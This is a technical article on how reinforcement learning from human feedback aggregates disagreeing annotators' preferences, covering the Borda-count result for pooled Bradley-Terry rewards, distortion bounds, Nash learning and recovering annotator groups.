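$$P_{\text{avg}}(A\succ B)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_i\,P_i(A\succ B)}{\sum_i w_i\,s_i},\qquad s_i=p_i(A)+p_i(B).$$

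The extra factor $s_i$ is the share of annotator $i$'s total preference that falls on the two options. For cold and lukewarm, it is 0.99 for annotator 1 and 0.10 for annotator 2. Averaging tastes therefore gives annotator 1 nearly ten times as much weight on this pair, which makes sense because annotator 2 doesn't much want either drink. Pooling choices ignores $s_i$, so annotator 2's 9 to 1 preference for lukewarm nearly cancels annotator 1's 10 to 1 preference for cold.

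The log-odds in the pooled row are 0.018 for cold over lukewarm, −0.018 for lukewarm over hot and 0 for cold over hot. The first two add up to the third, so a single set of rewards fits all three frequencies exactly, with 0.018 for cold, 0 for lukewarm and 0.018 for hot. Turned into a distribution, these rewards give lukewarm 33%, whereas each annotator's own preference for it is 9%.

Because the fit is exact, a developer could not tell from the pooled frequencies that the single-annotator model is wrong. This fit depends on the example's symmetry. If annotator 1 made 60% of the judgments, the first two log-odds would add up to 0.65 but the third would be 0.40, so a developer with enough data could detect the misfit.

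### Short sentences and long sentences

The second experiment uses text instead of coffee. Dumoulin and colleagues reuse the three small language models from their sentence-length test, all trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark. The short-sentence and long-sentence models serve as two annotators with opposite preferences. The all-lengths model generates the sentences they compare and is also the model to be tuned.

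The experiment generates 32,768 pairs. For each pair, a coin flip decides which of the two annotators chooses, and both follow the length-normalised Luce rule. Training uses the same rule, so its only wrong assumption is that one annotator made all the choices.

The tuned model writes medium-length sentences much more often than either the short-sentence or the long-sentence model. As in the coffee example, the result falls between what the two annotators want.

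A control experiment keeps the number of pairs, the training rule and the starting model the same, but uses one annotator to judge all the pairs. This annotator's implicit preference distribution is the average of the short-sentence and long-sentence models' distributions, so it favors short and long sentences over medium ones. A model tuned on these judgments learns to write both short and long sentences, with few in between. The difference from the earlier result must therefore come from having two annotators.

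The starting model had learned from sentences of all lengths and presumably already wrote plenty of medium ones. The opposing judgments may therefore have partly cancelled and left the model near where it began, rather than pushing it towards medium lengths. The comparison with the two annotators' models can't distinguish between these explanations. The control does show that the same amount of data was enough to move the model away from medium lengths when the judgments came from one annotator.

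Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers' tastes with a two-component model, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

A more recent simulation, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026), also has annotators who disagree about length. Its 60 raters were split into three equal groups. One preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another technical answers of 40 to 60 words, and the third detailed answers of 60 to 90 words. A single reward model trained on their pooled judgments predicted 46.9% of choices correctly, while separate models for three clusters reached 67.9%.

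That gap probably overstates how much pooling reduces accuracy. A coin flip would get 50%, and a pooled model that had learned the more common choice on each pair would do at least as well. The pooled model scored 46.9%, so it seems to have fitted badly for some other reason too, perhaps because the dataset had only 971 comparisons. Gopinadh and colleagues didn't go on to tune a language model, so their experiment doesn't show what one would write.

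### Is lukewarm coffee a failure?

Dumoulin and colleagues count lukewarm coffee as a failure, which is right if the aim is to reproduce what people like. In the three-temperature example, a model that matched the annotators' tastes would serve lukewarm coffee 9% of the time. The fitted distribution serves it 33% of the time, which leaves less probability for the drinks people want.

A developer may instead want the drink with the highest average log-preference, which is a natural aim because rewards in the Bradley-Terry model are log-preferences. Cold and hot each score −2.36, the average of log 0.90 and log 0.01, and lukewarm scores −2.41. The three drinks are nearly tied, so a model that serves them about equally often loses little by this measure. Lukewarm is the best choice for whichever annotator would be worst off, since both have a preference of 0.09 for it and one of them has a preference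 of only 0.01 for each alternative.

A small change in tastes makes lukewarm the clear winner. Suppose annotator 1's preferences are 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and annotator 2's are again the reverse. Lukewarm's average log-preference is then −1.66, compared with −2.41 for cold and hot, and it beats each of them in 57% of the pooled judgments. If developers then tune a model with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$, starting from equal probabilities, it serves lukewarm 90% of the time. That would suit someone who wants a compromise, but it doesn't match the annotators' tastes, since each one's preference for lukewarm is only 19%.

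Average log-preference has its own problem because it treats one person's reward scale as comparable with another's. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference measures how consistently someone chooses, not how much they care. A person with a mild but consistent preference for iced coffee would count for more than someone who badly wants hot coffee but sometimes picks the wrong cup. The pooled fit also doesn't calculate average log-preference. It behaves more like the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average probability of beating the others.

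People who have to share one result, such as an office with one coffee pot, need a compromise, but a chatbot writes a separate answer for each user. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) imagine a subjective question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. If the model always gives the more popular answer, 49% of users are unhappy every time. If it gives each answer in proportion to its popularity, everyone is unhappy about half the time. They conclude that the reward model should adapt to the user.

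They describe the choice as a game in which a player picks one of two answers and a random user then judges it. Write $z(h)$ for the probability that user $h$ prefers the first answer. The best possible result is

$$\max\big(\mathbb{E}[z(h)],\,1-\mathbb{E}[z(h)]\big)$$

if the player picks before learning who the user is, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(z(h),\,1-z(h)\big)\big]$$

if the player learns it first. The second number is never smaller. For cold and lukewarm coffee in the original example, a player who doesn't know the drinker can win 50.5% of the time, and one who does can win 90.5%. On this view the lukewarm coffee is mostly a symptom. A model that doesn't know who is drinking can't do well for both people, whatever it serves.

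The stronger objection to the pooled reward is that it hides the annotators' disagreement. If neither annotator cared about temperature, they would split every pair 50–50, and all three drinks would get the same reward. The two annotators in the example care a great deal, yet their pooled reward differs from that by only 0.018. A developer can't tell from this reward whether there is anything to compromise on, so even one who is happy to serve lukewarm coffee as a compromise has reason to keep a record of which annotator made each choice.

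Some evidence suggests that people do like balanced answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. For each prompt, participants chose among a balanced answer, two answers that expressed opposing values, and a default answer from the language model Llama 3.3. One contrast was between secular and traditional values. An answer scored 0 or 1 if it took a side and 0.5 if it was balanced. Each person's score was the average for the answers they chose, excluding default ones. The scores had a single peak near 0.5, although many people scored far from it.

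The single peak is some evidence for compromise, but it is easy to overinterpret. Someone who picks the secular answer half the time and the traditional one the other half also scores 0.5, without ever choosing a balanced answer. That person is more like the annotator in the sentence experiment who likes both extremes.

### How often real annotators disagree

The simulated annotators have fixed and opposed tastes. To find out how common such opposed tastes are among real people, researchers need datasets in which several people judge the same pair. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments from two such datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five.

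Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures exclude pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. In the pairs closest to the coffee example, each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it. These made up 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then read samples of the pairs people had disagreed on to find out why. A disagreement could have more than one cause.

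| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the answer should be | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| The prompt allowed more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause in both datasets, so the sentence experiment was a sensible test. But two people who disagree about one pair won't necessarily disagree in the same way about the next. Choices are partly random, so even people with identical tastes will sometimes disagree.

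*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in 73.9% of those where they had first called their preference strong. If every pair were equally hard, people who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time would repeat their choice 68% of the time, since $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. Two such people with exactly the same tastes would then disagree on 32% of comparisons. The sample is tiny, and the task is unusual because the answers differed in how they used a chatbot's memory of the user. Still, the result is a good reason not to attribute all of the 39% disagreement in MultiPref to opposed tastes.

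Agreement can also be much higher. In *TaP* (2025), three PhD students agreed on close to 80% of 300 pairs of Chinese answers. All three were native speakers with research interests in computer science, so they may have had similar tastes.

Comparing groups of annotators is another way to look for systematic differences. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) did this with MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two experts annotated each pair. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those pairs. In a separate dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and the experts they had recruited chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable cases.

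Chance could account for much of the disagreement that looks like evidence of two camps. When four people judge a toss-up and both groups happen to be unanimous, the groups will disagree half the time. If about 18% of the unanimous pairs were toss-ups, they would produce the whole 9.2%. Jha also found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all MultiPref pairs, with ties allowed, so expertise is a poor predictor of which answer someone will prefer.

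Some differences between people seem to be structured. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) found that a fairly small set of preferences accounts for much of the variation between people across many topics, which random slips wouldn't produce.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators' judgments may not record preferences at all, because people often answer without having a settled opinion or make one up on the spot. In its analysis, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Fitting a separate reward to each of those annotators would mostly model their inconsistency.

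Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that annotators can disagree because they read the instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both may be consistent, so their pooled judgments would look just like those of the two coffee drinkers. If the wording causes the disagreement, the sensible remedy is to rewrite the instructions rather than personalise the rewards.

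The amount of disagreement also depends on which answers people compare. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled answers to everyday prompts from 21 language models. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of a model's four answers leaned towards traditional values, or none leaned towards "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security. People who disagree about those values can't show it if every answer takes the same side. The team therefore asked a model to write deliberately different answers and collected a new dataset, Community Alignment, in which at least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Ordinary datasets may understate how much people differ, even though some of the disagreement they record is noise.

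These measurements don't give a precise rate of systematic disagreement, which would require the same group of people to judge the same pairs more than once. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several annotators per pair but no repeat judgments to separate taste from chance, and the only repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came from ten people. The 11% and 15% of pairs with strong preferences on both sides are probably the best available guide, although some of those preferences would no doubt change if the annotators judged the pairs again.

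Reward models trained on real judgments also behave differently from the one in the three-temperature example, which gives nearly equal scores to options that divide people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on both datasets, starting from Llama 3 8B, a 2024 language model. The difference in reward between two answers was about as large on pairs that divided people as on pairs where they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's judgment. A small difference in reward identified the divided pairs no better than chance.

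One likely reason is that the reward model has to score answers it has never seen. It learns general patterns from its training data, such as scoring detailed answers higher, and applies them to new pairs whether or not people would agree about those pairs. When real annotators disagree, the model may therefore follow the more common preference, leaving annotators with other preferences with neither their favourite nor a compromise.

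## What a reward fitted to pooled judgments measures

The reward fitted to the two coffee drinkers' pooled judgments described neither of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that such a reward ranks options by their Borda count, or average probability of winning a comparison. Their result covers every kind of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator had in mind. Because Borda count is a voting rule, results about elections carry over to reward models.

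### Why the reward follows Borda count

The theorem concerns a finite set of options. In context $z$, an annotator gets utility $u(a,z)$ from option $a$, picks whichever of two options has the higher utility, and flips a coin if they tie. The dataset doesn't record $z$, so developers see only $P(a\succ b)$, the share of judgments in which $a$ beats $b$. They sample every pair equally often and collect unlimited judgments. Their reward model can give any option any score.

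At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each reward is zero. For a single pair the slope is the predicted probability minus the true one, so adding up over all of $a$'s opponents gives

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}P(a\succ c).$$

The fit can get individual pairs wrong, but it matches each option's total number of wins. For the inconsistent annotator described earlier, if each pair is compared equally often, A wins 67% of its comparisons with one option and 60% with the other. The fit predicts 56% and 70%, but both sets of rates average about 63%.

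We add ½ to each side, as if $a$ had also been compared with itself and tied. The left side becomes $F(r(a))$, where $F(t)=\sum_c\sigma(t-r(c))$. Because the sum includes every option, $F$ is the same function for every $a$. The right side increases with $a$'s Borda count. Since $F$ is strictly increasing, one option has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

If some option wins every comparison, no finite best fit exists, but a small penalty on large rewards restores one without changing the argument. The proof doesn't depend on how individuals choose, so it also holds when each annotator makes random errors. It establishes only the order of the rewards, not their size.

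Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem in a simulation where the options were numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility was the number itself. At 0.8 and above, it was either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin flip. Average utility therefore equals the number throughout, so options near 1 are the best on average. But an option near 1 wins only about 55% of its comparisons, while one just below 0.8 wins about 90%. The fitted reward closely followed these win rates, not average utility.

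### Borda count and average utility

A developer may well want the reward to follow average utility, so that a large benefit to a few people can outweigh a small loss to many. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imagined chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out.

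Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the other 20%, who are low-income students. The average gain is $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2$, so mentioning it is better on average. Yet 80% of the judgments favor the answer that omits the grant, so the fitted reward for mentioning it is lower by $\log 4$, or 1.39. If developers start with a chatbot that mentions the grant half the time and tune it with $\beta=0.1$, it will mention the grant about once in a million answers. The outcome would be the same if the low-income students gained 1,000 units, because a judgment records only which answer the rater preferred.

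In that example the majority is on the wrong side of the average, but the two rankings can differ even when it isn't. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a case with three options:

| Share of annotators | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average utility** | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| **Borda count** | 60% | 65% | 25% |

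A has the highest average utility and wins 60% of the judgments against each of B and C. In voting theory, this makes A the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head to head. B still gets the highest reward, because it loses to A by only 60 to 40 but beats C by 90 to 10.

Borda count uses only the order in which each annotator ranks the options. The 60% in the top row rank A one place above B, and would still do so if they valued A at 3.1 instead of 10. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that an option's Borda count equals its average percentile in the annotators' rankings.

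An option's utility in each context is its average plus a deviation. The reward still ranks options by average utility if the deviations are independent across options and have the same distribution for each, and if near-ties are possible. An annotator who misjudges every answer by a random, normally distributed amount meets these conditions. The students don't, because the grant's deviation is either −2.2 or 8.8, while other content's is always zero if it is worth 0 to all of them. Hidden context can therefore change the order when it matters more for some options than for others.

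Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fitting method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons alone, however much data developers collect. Their proof uses two populations of annotators. In both, option A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, option B is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the rest, an average of 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, so any method that uses only the comparisons must rank the options the same way for both, and that ranking will be wrong for at least one.

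Richer data can help recover average utility. A reward fitted to numerical ratings by least squares converges to the average rating, which is the average utility if people use the scale in the same way. Repeated comparisons by the same person may also help, since someone who picks an option nine times out of ten presumably sees a bigger difference than someone who picks it six times. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repeats per person and task are needed to rank options by average utility, assuming each person follows the Bradley-Terry model.

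### When some pairs come up more often

Real datasets rarely contain every pair equally often, because the language model that writes the answers produces some kinds more often than others. If developers draw both options independently from one distribution, the proof still works with each pair weighted by how often it appears. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states this weighted version of the theorem, in which the reward ranks each option by its chance of beating an opponent drawn from that distribution.

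Changing the distribution can change the order, as it did for the inconsistent annotator. Take the three options in the table above, but draw A and B 45% of the time each and C only 10%. Counting a meeting with itself as half a win, the scores of A and B are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad &0.45\times0.5+0.45\times0.6+0.10\times0.6=55.5\%\\
\text{B:}\quad &0.45\times0.4+0.45\times0.5+0.10\times0.9=49.5\%
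\end{aligned}$$

A now comes first. B was ahead only because it had so many easy wins against C. When A and B are equally common, A ranks above B if C makes up less than a quarter of the draws. Near-copies have the same effect as frequent draws, so a dataset with five slightly different versions of C and one each of A and B would favour B.

Developers may also choose the two options as a pair, for example by matching a new answer against the current best. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, see no obvious counterpart to the Borda theorem for such cases. They raise the issue for Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranked language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes and deliberately oversampled new and highly ranked models.

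Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, measure how often the order changes in a simulated robotics task. A robot arm pushes a cube past an object it shouldn't touch, and a small language model predicts which of 12 outcomes will follow. A simulated judge knows the actual outcome, which is the hidden context, and picks whichever of two candidate outcomes is closer to it. Most of the candidates came from the model's own predictions, and a fifth were drawn evenly from all 12 outcomes. In 107 of 153 conditions, the best Bradley-Terry fit ranked the outcomes differently from the ordinary Borda count.

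That is 70%, but with 12 outcomes to rank, swapping two unlikely ones would presumably be enough to count. The judge was also a program with one fixed rule, so the figure is not an estimate for human annotators. It does show that the theorem's assumption of even draws can matter a good deal.

The size of the rewards was also a problem. When Shi and colleagues interpreted the fitted rewards as probabilities, they assigned an average of 37.9% to outcomes that never occurred under the condition in question. An outcome that never happens can still win comparisons by being closer than its rival to what did happen. Training raised the probability a model gave to such outcomes from 0.8% to around 40%, and this also happened when the candidates were drawn evenly.

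### Majority cycles and Nash learning

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

As with one person's cyclic preferences, the best-fitting single reward gives all three answers the same score, so tuning leaves the language model unchanged.

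*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a 2025 result that the probability of a majority cycle approaches one as the number of annotators grows. That can't be true of every population, since people who all rank the answers the same way never produce a cycle, so we can't infer from this result alone how common cycles are among real annotators.

Nash learning from human feedback, a 2024 method, uses the probability that one answer beats another instead of a reward. It treats training as a game between two language models, each optimized to write the answer that annotators prefer. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, which in this game is a model that no rival beats on average. Training normally keeps both models close to the starting model. Without that restriction, the method amounts to an older voting rule called maximal lotteries, which picks the winner at random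 with carefully chosen probabilities.

For the three people above, those probabilities are one third each. The difference from a reward is easier to see when the groups are unequal. Suppose 40% of people rank the answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 52.5% | 55% | 42.5% |
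| Fitted reward | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Tuned on the reward, β = 0.1, equal start | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| Nash policy, no restriction | 50% | 20% | 30% |

The reward favours B, although 65% of people prefer A to B. Every answer has an average margin of zero against the Nash policy. For instance, A leads B by 30 percentage points and trails C by 20, so its average margin is $0.2\times30-0.3\times20=0$.

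The Nash policy isn't obviously better for the people involved. It produces B least often, even though B has the widest support by Borda count, and it may give the same person A one day and C the next.

### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues compare the two approaches by their distortion. This is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the population where that ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half of that.

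They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, picking $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma\big(k\,(u(a)-u(b))\big)$. The number $k$ measures how consistently people pick the option they value more.

Some inconsistency is useful. In a rescaled version of the student example, high-income users value the grant information at 0 and other content at 0.1, while low-income users value them at 1 and 0. Average utility is 0.2 for the grant information and 0.08 for the other content, so always leaving out the grant information gives a ratio of 2.5. The table shows how often each group would choose the grant information.

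| Consistency | High-income users | Low-income users | Pooled judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 48% | 73% | 53% |
| $k=5$ | 38% | 99% | 50% |
| $k=10$ | 27% | 100% | 42% |
| No randomness | 0% | 100% | 20% |

At $k=1$, people with little at stake split almost evenly, and the pooled judgments favour the option with the higher average. As $k$ grows, both groups choose their preferred option more consistently, and the pooled judgments come closer to reflecting how many people prefer each option.

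This happens because the logistic curve is nearly straight for small differences in utility and flattens out for large ones. The quantity that matters is the ratio of its slope at zero to its average slope up to the largest possible difference:

$$D(k)=\frac{k/4}{\sigma(k)-\tfrac12}=\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}.$$

If people pick an option worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time, $k$ is about 4.60 and $D(k)$ is 2.34.

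| | Any policy allowed | Policy must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | at most $D(k)^2$; at least about $k$ when $k$ is large | can grow exponentially with $k$ |
| Nash learning | $D(k)$ | $D(k)$ |
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least $D(k)$ | at least $D(k)$ |

RLHF and DPO share a row because they lead to the same policy under these assumptions. At $k=4.60$, the upper bound on RLHF's distortion in the first column is 5.5. If developers don't draw the two options independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded.

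The bottom row comes from a constructed population with $k=4.60$, in which 2.3% of people value one special option at 1 and every other option at 0. The rest value the special option at 0 and every other option at 0.01. The shares are chosen so that every pair splits 50–50. The judgments therefore don't reveal which option is special, even though its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other. A method can only pick at random, and when there are many options it will nearly always pick the wrong one.

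Nash learning reaches this limit because no rival beats its policy, including the policy with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that the probability of $x$ beating $y$ exceeds one half by at most

$$\tfrac{k}{4}\,\bar u(x)-\big(\sigma(k)-\tfrac12\big)\,\bar u(y),$$

where $\bar u$ is average utility. With the Nash policy as $x$ and the best policy as $y$, this can't be negative, so the best policy's average utility is at most $D(k)$ times that of the Nash policy.

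The example behind the exponential result for RLHF is extreme. In it, $k=10$, and one person in 5,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. A's average utility is about 500 times B's. Both nearly always lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because of its few supporters. If almost every comparison involves C, B therefore gets a higher reward than A. This would do no harm if the tuned model could produce C. But the starting model almost never produces C, and the limit on how far the tuned model can move from the starting model keeps it that way, so the tuned model produces B.

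The order flips only if C appears about 21,000 times as often as A or B in the comparisons but almost never in the starting model's answers. That can't happen when the compared answers come from the starting model itself. Gölz and colleagues leave this more ordinary case open and have only the lower bound of about $k$ for it.

The bounds also assume that everyone has the same $k$, although how consistently people choose is a poor guide to how much they care. Nash learning's better guarantee is for the worst case, so it won't necessarily give people more on an ordinary dataset.

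One group can do badly even when the average is good. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the Nash guarantee to groups by letting the model's answers depend on which groups a user belongs to. With enough data, their method keeps distortion within $D(k)$ for every group at once, even if the groups overlap and each user supplies only one comparison. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is free to give, that group's distortion approaches 1.

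They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison per person and measured utility from ratings they had held back. Distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. The method requires developers to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to each. A college chatbot that knew which students came from low-income families could tell those students about the grant without bothering anyone else.

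### For and against Borda count

Borda count has merits as a way to combine judgments. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes it as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support, which may be what a developer wants from one model that serves everybody. It also limits the influence of extreme preferences. Weighting preferences by their strength would favour the Pell Grant, but it would also let a few people with very strong preferences outvote everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

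Borda count also has a practical advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among scoring rules, which give an option points for its place in each person's ranking, it is essentially the only one that developers can calculate from pooled win percentages. Counting first choices, for example, is a scoring rule that requires more information. If one person ranks three options B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if the rankings are A, B, C and C, B, A, but the first choices are different. Some rules that are not scoring rules can be calculated from the percentages. Copeland's rule counts how many rivals an option beats by a majority, and it would pick A in the table with average utilities of 6, 2.8 and 2.

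That table also illustrates the standard objection to Borda count, that it can pass over an option a majority prefers to each of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that averaging can dilute what a large group strongly wants and smooth away rare but important preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* reports that RLHF does respect majorities if a single evaluator judges each pair. This is consistent with the objection, because an option that has won its only comparison with every rival necessarily has the highest Borda count. But only the evaluators who judged those pairs preferred it, and others might have chosen differently.

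Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the same table, B comes first when developers draw pairs evenly, with a Borda count of 65% against 60% for A. People who like A best can put A first by claiming to prefer C to B. If slightly more than 10% of all annotators do this, B wins less than 80% of its comparisons with C, and its Borda count drops below 60%. In this example, the lie raises average utility from 2.8 to 6. But people who rank A last can lie too. If those who like C best claim to prefer B to C, twice as many of A's supporters must lie for A to come first.

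*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a method as strategyproof if no annotator can expect to get a policy they prefer by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other annotators do. A weaker version allows a gain of at most $\varepsilon$. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes one approximately strategyproof method, the Median-of-MLEs, which relies on a median of fitted estimates. One annotator's exaggeration moves a median less than it moves an average.

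The incentive to misreport follows from voting theory and isn't evidence that annotators do it. A paid annotator who compares answers to strangers' prompts has little to gain from misreporting and can't see the other judgments. Misreporting is more plausible when raters also use the model and roughly know what others prefer, as they might on a public leaderboard.

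## Recovering groups of annotators from their judgments

Pooled judgments don't record who made each choice, but developers can sometimes recover part of that information. Dumoulin and colleagues did this for their two coffee drinkers by assuming two annotators instead of one and fitting both at once. Whether this method works elsewhere depends mostly on what each annotator contributes. One choice between two options gives very little information about groups, while a choice among three options or a second answer from the same person can give a lot.

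### Fitting two annotators at once

Write $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ for the two preference distributions to be estimated, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the annotators' shares of the judgments, which sum to one. The two-component model gives A a probability of beating B of

$$P(A\succ B)=w_1\,\frac{\pi_1(A)}{\pi_1(A)+\pi_1(B)}+w_2\,\frac{\pi_2(A)}{\pi_2(A)+\pi_2(B)}.$$

Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss. Since the formula is exactly how the simulation produced the pooled judgments, the annotator model is now correct.

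Both components start as copies of the same model, with a little random noise added. Without the noise, two copies with equal shares would receive identical updates and never separate. After training, one component matched the iced-coffee drinker and the other matched the hot-coffee drinker, although the data didn't identify the annotators.

The method failed on the sentence-length task, and Dumoulin and colleagues don't explain why. The task's two annotators had nearly opposite preferences, so the pooled judgments favoured short sentences over long ones only about 53% of the time. The comparisons also covered a tiny fraction of the possible sentences.

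The model also needs the correct number of groups in advance. If the number is too low, it blends some groups together again. Dumoulin and colleagues call this requirement an important drawback and suggest replacing the group label with a continuous variable, but they had not tried it.

### What one choice per person can reveal

A model with three drinks and two groups has five unknowns: two free numbers in each group's preference distribution, plus the first group's share. Anonymous pairwise judgments give only three frequencies, one for each pair, so many combinations of groups fit them equally well.

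More options improve the count. With $n$ options, two groups have $2n-1$ unknowns and there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so from five options upwards the frequencies outnumber the unknowns. That still doesn't guarantee a unique answer, as Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer,

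$$r(x,y)=\beta^{\top}\psi(x,y),$$

where the features $\psi$ might measure relevance or style and the weights $\beta$ differ between people. The goal is to recover the distribution of $\beta$ in the population.

If each person makes only one choice between two options, the distribution of weights across the population is not identifiable. Different populations can give the same choice probabilities on every pair, so we can't tell them apart even with unlimited data. To see why, suppose half the population has weights $\beta$ and the other half has $-\beta$. If the first half picks A with probability $p$, the second half picks it with probability $1-p$, so every pair splits 50–50 whatever $\beta$ is.

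The same cancellation can hide a minority. In an earlier example, one annotator had rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for answers A, B and C, and the other flipped a coin. The table compares a population split equally between these two types with one that has no coin-flippers.

| Population | A over B | B over C | A over C | First choice among all three: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half have rewards 4, 2, 0; half flip a coin | 69% | 69% | 74% | 60%, 23%, 17% |
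| Three quarters have rewards 4, 2, 0; one quarter have 0, 2, 4 | 69% | 69% | 74% | 65%, 12%, 23% |

The two populations have identical pairwise frequencies but different first choices. A developer could ignore the coin-flippers in the first population, but in the second, a quarter of people want the opposite of what the majority wants.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics, by Fox and others (2012), to show that choices among three or more options can identify the whole distribution of $\beta$. One choice per person is enough, and people need only name their favourite. The theorem has several conditions besides the linear reward and the logistic form of the choices:

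- The options' features must vary over a continuous range around zero.
- People's tastes must be unrelated to the options they see.
- Very extreme tastes must be rare enough for the distribution's moments to determine it.

So the three options shown have to change from person to person. If everyone chose among the same three coffees, their first choices would give only two free frequencies, fewer than the pairwise data gave. The condition about tastes is also easy to break outside a controlled study, because people who write their own prompts choose which questions they see answered, and a doctor and a teenager probably won't ask the same things.

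### Why the coffee simulation worked

The impossibility result seems to contradict the coffee simulation, which recovered two groups from anonymous pairs. But it says only that some populations can't be recovered. In the linear model, if $d$ is the difference between two options' features, the pooled choice probability is

$$P(A\succ B)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tanh(\beta^{\top}d/2)\big].$$

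Reversing the sign of $\beta$ reverses the sign of the tanh term, so equal numbers of people with exactly opposite weights cancel out. An indifferent person has $\beta=0$ and adds nothing. If a population has finitely many types, none of them indifferent and no two exactly opposite, then nothing cancels, and choices over a rich enough set of pairs determine the types and their shares.

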